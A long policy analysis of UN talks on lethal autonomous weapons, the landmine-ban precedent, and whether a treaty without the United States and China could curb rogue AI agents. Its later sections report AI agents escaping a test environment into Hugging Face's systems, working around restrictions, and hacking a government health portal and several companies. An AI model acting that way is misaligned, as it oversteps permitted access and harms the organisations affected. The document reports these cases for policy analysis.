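The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in London in April 2013 with support from Human Rights Watch, which also co-founded the landmine campaign. The new campaign now has more than 300 member organisations, according to *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, a report in the Mexican newspaper Excélsior. Lawfare, an American legal publication, describes the new campaign's aim as a pre-emptive ban. The landmine campaign, by contrast, asked armies to give up a weapon they already owned by the million.

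Governments took up autonomous weapons in 2014 in the CCW, the consensus forum that supporters of the landmine ban had left. After three years of informal meetings, they set up a group of government experts. India chaired its first session in 2017, according to *Rules about LAWS*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times. The group discussed the issue for years without a mandate to draft anything.

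In 2023 CCW members asked the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", still by consensus and without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, produced a draft and revised it from session to session. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 states said they were ready to negotiate based on this draft in September 2025, and more than 70 a year later.

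The experts' last session ended on 5 September 2026. A day earlier, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that opposition from the United States and Russia put any result in doubt. Nearly 130 countries nevertheless agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026). They could not agree to start negotiating a treaty, and the head of Stop Killer Robots accused the two powers and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

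### The review conference of November 2026

That left the decision to the CCW's review conference, which meets every five years and opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines.

Russia held up the opening day by demanding that observers speak only at the end, a demand no other state backed, according to International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Excélsior had already reported that Russia was fighting over procedure to keep the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the conference.

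Delegates reached a compromise at about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The experts now have two years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and to recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate".

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, describes the same result as a collapse. The new mandate is slightly stronger than the 2023 one because the experts must now work on an instrument itself rather than a list of its possible elements. But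 any of the CCW's 128 members can still block the result in 2028.

### How governments voted

No government has a veto in the UN General Assembly, and large majorities there have supported regulation. The table shows the votes in the First Committee, where all UN members vote on disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly does. The figures come from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, the same group's account of the 2025 vote, and Excélsior.

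| Year | In favour | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Totals in the full Assembly differ because some delegations miss one of the two votes. In December 2024 the Assembly passed that year's resolution by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2024).

The vote totals hardly changed as the resolutions became more demanding. In 2023 governments asked the Secretary-General for a report on autonomous weapons. In 2026 they called for negotiations on new rules, and the resolution still received 163 votes. The majority's support has therefore become firmer, though voting for negotiations commits a government to very little.

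Russia voted against the resolution in both 2023 and 2026, and China abstained both times. The United States supported it in 2023 but joined Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea in opposing it in 2026. The 2026 text was more demanding, which may explain part of that change, but the Trump administration has also opposed the UN resolution on cluster munitions. India voted against the resolution in 2023 but was not among the five opponents in 2026.

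### What the four powers want

American officials have long argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons and that more precise weapons could spare civilians. They would accept written guidance on good practice but not a ban. In March 2026, according to the Hindustan Times, the Trump administration said American policy did not forbid developing or using such weapons.

Russia has questioned for years whether autonomous weapons are ready for regulation. Its objections resemble the ones it makes about mines. But on mines it praised the CCW as the proper forum, while in November 2026 it used the CCW's rules to delay the discussion of autonomous weapons.

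China says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured". Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that this ambiguity is calculated. Since 2018 Chinese diplomats have also hinted at support for a ban on using autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. Such a ban would let China build and stockpile the weapons, and would constrain it only once a war began.

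India is harder to classify. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that Lex International, a Geneva group that funds advocacy on such issues, listed India in September 2026 among the main opponents of negotiations, alongside the United States, Russia and Israel. In *India's Explanations of Vote* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025), Indian diplomats supported a separate resolution on military AI but insisted that only humanitarian law, not human rights law, governs how armies use it. India thus accepts some legal limits on these weapons but reserves the right to decide how they apply to its own army.

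### Why the landmine model fits badly

Campaigners against mines argued that a mine cannot tell a soldier from a child, and campaigners against autonomous weapons have made a similar argument, which could weaken over time. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, by the German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, points out that anyone who objects only that a machine cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers must accept the machine once it can. Rosert and Sauer support the campaign's goal but criticise its strategy, and Sauer belongs to a scientists' group that co-founded the campaign.

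In their wider comparison of the campaign with those against landmines and blinding lasers, they first point out that a mine is an object, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. A crew may switch it on for one part of a mission and off for the next. The treaty would have to separate acceptable uses of a machine from unacceptable ones, and a use is much harder to stigmatise than an object that everyone can recognise.

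Governments have now agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, something sceptics used to call impossible, but a ban would still lack the part of the mine treaty that has been hardest to reverse, the destruction of stockpiles. Most antipersonnel mines have no legal mode, so members of the Ottawa Convention could simply destroy them. The convention does ban a function in some cases, since the MOB directional mine is illegal only in its victim-triggered mode. Nearly every autonomous weapon would be a borderline case like the MOB, so members would have little to destroy except software, which they could reinstall within hours.

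People still disagree about whether autonomous weapons are in use. International Business Times UK cites experts who see no evidence of fully autonomous lethal weapons being used, while Citizen Digital reports that countries already use weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Both can be right if the first claim covers only weapons that seek out people and the second includes air defences. A treaty would have to specify which of these weapons it covers.

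Verification is a more serious problem, and the answer to it is weaker. A drone under human control can look exactly like one that chooses its own targets. Photographs were enough to identify the mines near Shiraz, but a photograph of a wrecked drone would rarely show whether a person had approved the strike. An army could offer its computer logs as proof, but it would have to hand over military secrets, and outsiders would need to trust that nobody had altered the files. The Ottawa Convention can do without routine inspections because campaigners and journalists can find violations on the ground, but they would find far fewer violations of a ban on autonomous weapons.

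The campaign also lacks victims whose injuries it can clearly attribute to autonomous weapons. Landmines left survivors with missing limbs, and photographs of them did much to turn governments against mines. According to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), the UN attributed 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026 to drones. But people still control these drones remotely, so the deaths are little evidence of the effect of removing the operator.

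Supporters can answer that governments banned blinding laser weapons through the CCW in 1995, before armies had used them widely. The United States at first opposed that ban, then led support for it. This is the best precedent for an advance ban that includes the major powers. It worked partly because everyone could imagine going blind, but also because the lasers had hardly any military value.

Autonomous weapons have great military value. A drone that chooses its own targets can keep working when an enemy jams its radio link, which can make a remotely piloted drone useless. One soldier could also send out many autonomous drones at once. American commanders seem to have avoided mines mainly because they had little need for them. The biggest difference between the two cases is that commanders would not have this reason to avoid autonomous weapons.

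Rosert and Sauer propose arguing from human dignity instead of accuracy, and requiring human control over the use of force instead of banning a class of weapon. The Red Cross already makes the dignity argument. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told reporters that better technology cannot remove the ethical objection to leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm. Requiring human control would avoid the need for a perfect list of banned machines, but it would not make violations easier to detect. It would also remove the advantage armies most want from autonomy, a weapon that keeps working when no human can reach it. In a later article, *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer still calls regulation both feasible and imperative.

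### With the powers or without them

The Red Cross proposes a narrower ban than the campaign's slogan suggests. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control, and would restrict the rest. The first prohibition resembles the Ottawa Convention, which bans mines designed for people but not those designed for vehicles. The second is closer to concerns about rogue AI agents. Laurent Gisel of the Red Cross said in November 2026 that recent advances in AI had made regulation more urgent, and Excélsior connected his remark with cases of agents exceeding their authority.

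Governments that want such a ban can keep working in the CCW, where the major military powers can weaken it, or write a treaty elsewhere that those powers will probably refuse to join. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* observes that the landmine and cluster-munition campaigns each gave up on the CCW after one failed attempt, while opponents of autonomous weapons had stayed through two review conferences (now three).

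The main practical objection to leaving has become weaker. In 2020 only 30 CCW members supported a ban, no influential government was leading the effort, and Rosert and Sauer judged that the campaign was not ready to move. They put the share of states needed to draw in the others at about a third, which would be 65 of the UN's 193 members. More than 70 states now say they are ready to negotiate on the existing draft. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Stop Killer Robots counts 130 states in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against. Four of the seven sponsors of the one-year plan, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand, know how to run such a process because they hosted conferences that led to the mine or cluster-munition ban.

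Campaigners expect a treaty to have some effect on the major powers even if they don't join. Human Rights Watch (2020) argued that the stigma it creates could influence non-members and armed groups. The record on mines gives only modest support for this in the case of the powers, since stigma changed American governments' promises much more than Russia's or Myanmar's conduct in war. Armed groups may be even harder to influence. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risks, told KPBS that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or build some autonomous weapons. If she is right, a ban on sales would fail for the same reason it fails against improvised mines.

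Those who prefer to stay in the CCW argue that rules on autonomous weapons matter most for the armies likely to build them. Even a modest agreement could protect more people, if the United States and Russia followed it, than a strict ban that bound only countries without such weapons. This argument depends on the major powers accepting limits that would change what they do. The American proposal contained no binding limits, and Russia has not said what it would accept.

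States could also stay in the CCW and escape the veto by taking decisions there by majority. Consensus is a tradition in the CCW rather than a requirement of its text, and Rosert and Sauer suggested challenging it. But a new protocol binds only the states that accept it, so if the other states adopted a strong text by majority vote, the major powers could decline it as easily as they declined the Ottawa Convention. Majority voting would mainly help to answer the complaint that other governments had gone outside the UN.

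The CCW probably has no better than a one-in-ten chance of adopting a binding prohibition by the end of 2028. The chance that a group of states starts separate negotiations by 2030 is perhaps two in five. France and Germany are among at least 50 countries that want a strict timetable for binding rules, but they have yet to show that they would proceed without the United States while they depend on it for their defence.

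Supporters of a treaty outside the CCW might also lose the chance of a weaker agreement within it. CCW members adopted modest rules on mines before the Ottawa Convention existed, and all four powers accepted them. Their last attempt at similar rules on cluster munitions came after the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and it failed.

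## AI rules without the United States and China: what member states would control

A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover the AI agents that companies already use to write software, handle office work and test computer security. Any of these agents could go rogue without being part of a weapon, so a ban meant to prevent that would have to cover them. American and Chinese developers build nearly all of the most capable agents, and neither country's government wants such a ban.

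### A treaty to judge

Suppose a group of states adopts a treaty modelled on the Ottawa Convention. Members may not develop, run or import general-purpose AI agents above a stated level of autonomy. The ban covers armed forces and research laboratories as well as companies, and using a foreign agent over the internet counts as importing it. The United States and China stay out, but the members include the European Union, Britain, Norway, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea. This assumption is generous, because South Korea joined neither weapons ban, but it shows how much a strong membership could do.

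The level is hard to set. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI systems by how much control people have given up.

| Level | What the AI model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which path the program takes | How each path works |
| Tool call | How to use a tool, and with what inputs | What the program does |
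| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and whether to go on | Which tools exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues that developers should stop short of full autonomy, the top level on its scale, which it defines as agents "writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". But coding agents already write and run their own code, usually inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer system. Whether such an agent counts as fully autonomous depends on whether the sandbox contains it, and the developer may discover that it doesn't only when the agent gets out.

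A treaty would do better to set the threshold by what an agent can do in tests. The ban considered here would cover any general-purpose agent that can write and run its own code and finish, without help, tasks that take a skilled person more than a working day. Agents limited to shorter tasks would stay legal, as would single-purpose systems such as self-driving cars.

### The argument over autonomous agents

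Mitchell and her co-authors worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the company in 2026. Mitchell and her co-authors examined how 14 values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency, change as a system gains autonomy. Risks to safety, privacy and security all increase. A small error can compound over many steps when nobody checks each one, and an outsider who hijacks an agent gains access to everything the agent can reach. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and only human cross-checking revealed the mistake.

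Mitchell and colleagues conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit, which is a stronger claim than their analysis supports. They accept that more autonomous agents can be more helpful and efficient, and they reasoned from examples without measuring the benefits or the risks. Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could correct for human error and that very capable AI could help with climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that developers can build capable systems and still keep a person in control. That is true in principle, but a person who has to approve hundreds of steps an hour will soon stop reading them.

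In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose a different kind of system, a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. To keep it from developing goals, they would train it towards an objective that does not depend on its effects in the world, or let people ask it only about hypothetical situations. They hope researchers could use it to design smarter AI, a task they consider especially dangerous to give to agents.

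One difficulty is that a user can turn a system that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. In Mitchell et al.'s sample code, the loop that makes a multi-step agent takes two lines. Member states could punish people who add such a loop within their territory, but could not stop a developer in California or Hangzhou from adding one. Customers will also often pay more for an agent that finishes a job than for a system that explains how to do it.

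### What existing proposals assume about holdouts

The most detailed draft treaty on advanced AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting, possibly for decades, progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. States would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Owners would have to keep any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in total in 2025 and would need roughly four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations at ordinary training speeds.

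Better algorithms would weaken these limits. Scher and his co-authors cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>22</sup>, the level below which nobody would check. The draft therefore also bans some AI research.

The proposed agreement also relies on both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) therefore presents the text as an agreement between the two. By the same reasoning, a treaty that neither country joined would not delay the most capable systems at all, unless its members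 could slow developers in the countries outside it.

In a separate post about countries that refuse to join, MIRI argues that partial adoption is "not a deal-breaker", but it assumes a coalition that includes the United States and China and controls the world's chips. Countries outside it would lose access to those chips, face import bans on their AI services, and risk sanctions or even sabotage if they pursued superintelligence. A member that left would have 12 months to help neutralise its chip clusters and would still face those penalties afterwards, whereas Finland faced no comparable requirement or penalties when it left the Ottawa Convention.

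*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains this severity by citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined that treaty and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left it and did the same. MIRI thinks a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so one successful holdout would defeat an AI treaty. A landmine ban, by contrast, still saves people in member states whatever Russia does.

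Other proposals start with middle powers, countries that have some economic or diplomatic weight but could not win an AI race. Mint's opinion article *With China and the US locked in an AI race* argues that other countries should not wait for either power, because each can use the other's progress as an excuse not to slow down. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr would make access to middle powers' combined markets conditional on safety tests and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Their plan assumes that American and Chinese companies would comply to keep customers in those markets, even if their governments refused to sign anything.

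A more aggressive plan would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. Members would punish dangerous AI research with trade restrictions that could escalate to complete economic isolation. The plan assumes that the powers would eventually rather join than be cut off. The members assumed here have about 30 percent of world output but less than 10 percent of the population, so they would need India or several other populous countries.

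The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal, urged governments to agree on enforceable limits for AI by the end of 2026. The same limits were meant to apply to all advanced developers, and the appeal included no separate plan for holdouts. Governments have not reached such an agreement.

The closest that countries have come to an AI treaty without the United States and China is a joint statement in autumn 2026, in which 20 countries and the European Union called for measures to control the most advanced models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Norway and Finland led it and that Britain was absent. The United States, China and India did not sign, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. The statement imposes no duties, so it shows only which governments might join a treaty.

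### Chips and the machines that make them

Likely members' strongest leverage is their control over the supply of chips, which depends on a few companies, according to MIRI's post. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that etch the smallest circuits. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of the processors, most of which American companies design. The Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron dominate the fast memory that sits beside the processors. Japan and Europe also supply wafers, optics and production equipment, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

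A treaty against agents would not automatically stop the trade in memory chips, because selling a chip is not the same as developing or importing an agent. Members might interpret a ban on "assisting" prohibited activity as covering chip sales. But members of the Oslo convention already disagree about how much that word covers, and chips bring in far more money than cluster munitions. The drafters would have to ban the supply of chips explicitly, and the countries that make them would probably refuse to agree.

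If members stopped supplying the United States, its developers would lose access to new chips within months but could keep using the ones they had. Chips wear out and become obsolete, so the pressure would grow each year. Meanwhile, the US government would pay for more production at home, where Micron has its headquarters and TSMC has already opened a factory. Memory and processors would be difficult to replace, and ASML's machines would be even harder, although those already in American factories would keep working as long as someone could maintain them.

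American retaliation would be severe. Brookings expects that even a mild effort by middle powers to build their own AI could lead Washington to restrict exports of advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, impose tariffs or use its security relationships as leverage. American rules already cover some chip-making equipment built abroad with American technology. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots, plans to use about 27,500 chips from Nvidia, an American company. South Korea and Taiwan also depend on American military support. Taiwan could not easily join the treaty because most states do not recognise it.

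Forethought, a research group, has discussed a tougher threat, in which middle powers would sell chips and equipment to China if the United States denied them access to its best AI. It concedes that this is far outside what governments would now consider. The threat would also make little sense for a treaty meant to reduce the number of dangerous agents, because it would redirect chips from one holdout to the other. The chance that members would cut off the United States to enforce a ban on agents is probably below one in fifty.

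Members have already used much of this power against China, at American urging. In 2023 the United States persuaded Japan to restrict exports of key chip-making equipment. According to the MIT Center for International Studies, some in Tokyo feared this would provoke Beijing and hurt Japanese firms with many Chinese customers. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling has weakened such controls and that AI progress no longer depends as much on having the best chips. MIRI's estimate of a six-month gap fits that view, though the gap might have closed without the controls.

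Member states would have much less finished AI to withhold. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, has examined how export controls could apply to models, algorithms and training data. But according to figures cited by Brookings, the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight.

### Market access and the EU AI Act

The European Union already sets conditions on access to its market through its AI Act, which applies to companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they train them. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules by demanding information, testing a model, and restricting or withdrawing it from the market. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, including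 loss of control, and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, ten times the level at which MIRI would ban training.

The AI Act is a partial regime because it regulates the most capable models without banning them and mostly concerns products on the European market. It exempts military uses and systems built only for scientific research. An American company can develop, test and run a dangerous agent in its own offices without offering it to anyone in Europe. The break-in at Hugging Face came from a developer's own testing, so a ban on imports would not have stopped it.

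A complete import ban may put less pressure on foreign developers than the AI Act does. Under the Act, a company can keep its European customers by making its models safer. Under a ban, it would gain no European customers by making a prohibited agent safer. The ban would mainly encourage it to offer members a less autonomous version and sell the original elsewhere. Companies can quickly change what they offer in each market. In 2024 Meta withheld some new models from the EU because of uncertainty about European rules, but released them in other countries.

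Member states could put more pressure on companies by excluding every product of any company that builds banned agents anywhere, much as Norway's wealth fund excluded all of Textron. The rule would cover search engines, office software and cloud services as well as agents, and would threaten a large part of American technology companies' foreign income. But hospitals and ministries in member states depend on those services and could not replace them within a few years. European governments would be very unlikely to accept that disruption in order to stop agents running in another country.

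Government purchasing is a more practical way to use the market. Brookings puts public purchases in the EU at about €2 trillion a year, roughly 13.6 percent of the bloc's output. Members could give contracts only to companies that keep to agreed limits on agents, starting with contracts for hospitals, power grids and other critical services. This would reward safer suppliers without closing the whole market to the others, though world trade rules limit how far governments may discriminate against foreign bidders.

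Chinese developers have less to lose from any of these measures because many of them publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to the Indian Express. A member state could prosecute a company for building a banned agent on one, but border controls could not keep the model out, and the loss of users who pay nothing would put little pressure on Beijing.

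An import ban also has drawbacks for members. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that middle powers should import the most advanced AI systems because they need them and cannot easily build their own. Firms in member states would have to compete with American and Chinese firms that used stronger agents, and a government under cyberattack might want such agents for defence. These disadvantages would grow as agents improved.

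The United States could retaliate by withholding access to AI. In June 2026 an American order barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. A state that had already banned the most autonomous agents would be hurt less by losing access to them, but its companies would still depend on ordinary models and cloud services.

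The United States might retaliate before anyone signed a treaty. Japan, South Korea and the EU belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group of 24 signatories that coordinates AI supply chains. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August 2026. It would have told governments that they could not combine membership of Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is unclear whether Washington sent the letter. A ban on agents that American companies sell would almost certainly conflict with American expectations.

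### Data centres, researchers and capital

Members have few of the world's AI data centres. The United States and China host around 90 percent of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*. If members closed their data centres to banned agents, American companies would have to move some work home and serve foreign customers more slowly. Chinese companies would barely be affected. Members would be hurt most, because they would lose construction and investment that they have been trying to attract.

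Scher and his co-authors think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to the research they would restrict. If Britain joined, Google DeepMind, a leading developer with its headquarters in London, would have to stop some of its work there or move it. Members could also forbid their citizens to help build banned agents abroad, and MIRI proposes a similar rule.

But the holdouts would welcome these researchers. A scientist who moved from London to California would probably earn more, and could ignore a British prosecution while she stayed there. MIRI itself warns that a few such moves could greatly help programmes outside a treaty. Members might therefore slow some projects for a year or two but push more of the best researchers to the United States, where the treaty would not apply.

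Withholding capital could put more pressure on AI developers than on most arms manufacturers, because AI developers need far more outside money, but American investors could replace most of what member states withdrew. SoftBank, a Japanese company, is one of OpenAI's largest investors, and refusing a developer new money would hurt it more than selling existing shares, which had little effect on Textron. But American private investment in AI reached almost $286 billion in 2025, and Brookings expects five American technology companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, largely on AI infrastructure. The EU's programme for very large AI data centres aims at only about €30 billion in public and private money. SoftBank and European pension funds would also give up any future profits by withdrawing. China's private AI investment was much smaller, at $12.4 billion, but that figure leaves out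 much of the money the state directs.

The table gives rough estimates of how long developers in each country would need to work around a complete cut-off by members.

| What members would withhold | American developers | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | More than five years | More than five years, but already without the newest |
| Processors and memory | Three to five years | Three years or more, but already partly cut off |
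| Customers | Weeks to change products, a year or two to replace the income | Weeks |
| Data centres | Under a year | Almost no time |
| Researchers | One to two years | Under a year |
| Capital | A few months | Almost no time |

The measures that would burden members least are therefore the ones developers could work around fastest. Only cutting off chips would slow American companies much, but the countries able to do it depend on the United States for defence or technology. A treaty of this kind would probably change what American companies sell in member states but have little effect on what they build at home.

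### What the two powers have accepted instead

The American government prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign.

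The accord is one page long. Each company promises to monitor its models, including for attempts to hack or enter other computer systems, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor and an independent committee of the board then review the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text names no common auditor or testing method. Nobody can enforce the promises in court, though Trump called them "morally binding".

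These promises address rogue agents more directly than most international proposals do, and they apply inside the developers' laboratories, where an import ban would not. Their weakness is that each company chooses its own auditor and can leave whenever a competitor gets ahead. Companies may still honour them for a while, because another incident would be expensive and the signatories have accepted that the measures could later become law. Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities, so the report is due at the start of February 2027.

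China has no part in the accord. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in late September, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on advanced AI and set up a channel to warn each other about dangerous incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said one likely reason for a warning would be an agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on.

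In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China also expected to compare how they test advanced models before release. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that Bessent told his audience to have no illusions about the two countries' differences. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most that their relations allow.

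Neither the accord nor the dialogue obliges a government to restrict any agent. Both are therefore weaker than Amended Protocol II, the rule on mines that all four holdouts accepted, which is binding law with specific technical requirements. A warning channel could still keep the United States or China from mistaking a rogue agent's attack for a deliberate one by the other. Other countries would depend on what Washington and Beijing chose to share. Australia, which says that an OpenAI agent breached a government health-data portal, is not part of the channel.

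## How much rogue-agent risk a partial ban on AI agents could remove

Australia has joined both weapons bans and is assumed to join the treaty on AI agents. Membership would not have protected it in June 2026, because the agent that entered its government's health-data portal belonged to an American company. Clearing mines makes a country's farmland safer whatever its neighbours do, but a country that bans agents is still exposed to agents from other countries. Most of the value of a partial ban therefore depends on what happens in countries outside it.

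### Where the 2026 incidents came from

In June, an OpenAI agent obtained non-public files from the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had hacked three other organisations during tests, and it later found a fourth incident, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked another company. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

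American developers made all of these agents, but some of the harm was abroad. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI's agents also left unwanted messages on a German wiki and on the personal sites of Polish technology workers. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that by late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them.

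No Chinese developer appears on this list. That is only weak evidence that Chinese agents behave better, because the American cases mostly became public when companies searched their own records or journalists asked questions.

The known damage is small. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the Medicare hack as minor, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, and the files contained general statistics rather than patients' records. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, though better evidence of where one would probably start.

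Some critics blame the companies more than the technology. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, argued that switching off safeguards for a test is a human decision, according to WTOP's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). His argument fits the cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta, which those companies traced to test systems that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Better test systems would prevent such accidents with far less burden than a ban. His argument fits OpenAI's cases less well, because its agents worked around restrictions that were in place.

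### Total effort and the weakest participant

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that researchers who propose international agreements on AI often argue that no single country can contain the harm. That is true of many problems, but treaties solve some much better than others. The economist Scott Barrett offered an explanation in *Critical Factors for Providing Transnational Public Goods* (2006), a paper for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods.

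Barrett argued that for some problems, the result depends on countries' total effort. A tonne of greenhouse gas does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so every country that cuts its emissions helps a little. For other problems, the result depends on whichever country does least. For example, a disease is not eradicated until every country has eliminated it. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* cites a 1983 illustration of an island whose protection from floods depends on its lowest dyke.

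A partial ban should reduce the number of small break-ins by rogue agents, because there would be fewer agents. A catastrophic loss of control, in which agents do enormous damage across borders before anyone can stop them, is different because one careless developer would be enough to cause it.

Barrett warned that a treaty may be the wrong instrument when success depends on every state taking part, because states can decline to join. He pointed out that the World Health Organization avoids this problem by binding every member to its health regulations unless the member opts out. A similar rule would not help much with AI agents, because the United States and China would opt out.

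Trade penalties can also persuade reluctant states to join a treaty. *Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly 2009), a review of Barrett's book of the same name, contrasts two environmental treaties. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, imposed trade sanctions on non-members once enough countries had signed. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change applied only to 38 wealthy countries and gave the other 150 or so a reason to leave emissions cuts to them.

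Anomaly adds that the Montreal Protocol was much cheaper to obey, because industry had inexpensive substitutes for the banned chemicals. There is no cheap substitute for a highly autonomous agent. The members assumed here also have little to threaten the United States with except chips, which they would be very unlikely to withhold. A ban on agents would therefore resemble the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States never ratified, more than the Montreal Protocol.

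### An example with twelve developers

The risk of a catastrophic loss of control rises with the number of developers. Suppose there are 12 developers, each with an independent 2 percent chance of such a catastrophe per year. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The chance that all 12 get through a year safely is (0.98)<sup>12</sup>, or about 78.5 percent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 21.5 percent.

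| Case | Developers | Yearly chance for each | Yearly chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 12 | 2% | 21.5% |
| Ban removes two | 10 | 2% | 18.3% |
| Ban removes two and the others become safer | 10 | 1.5% | 14.0% |
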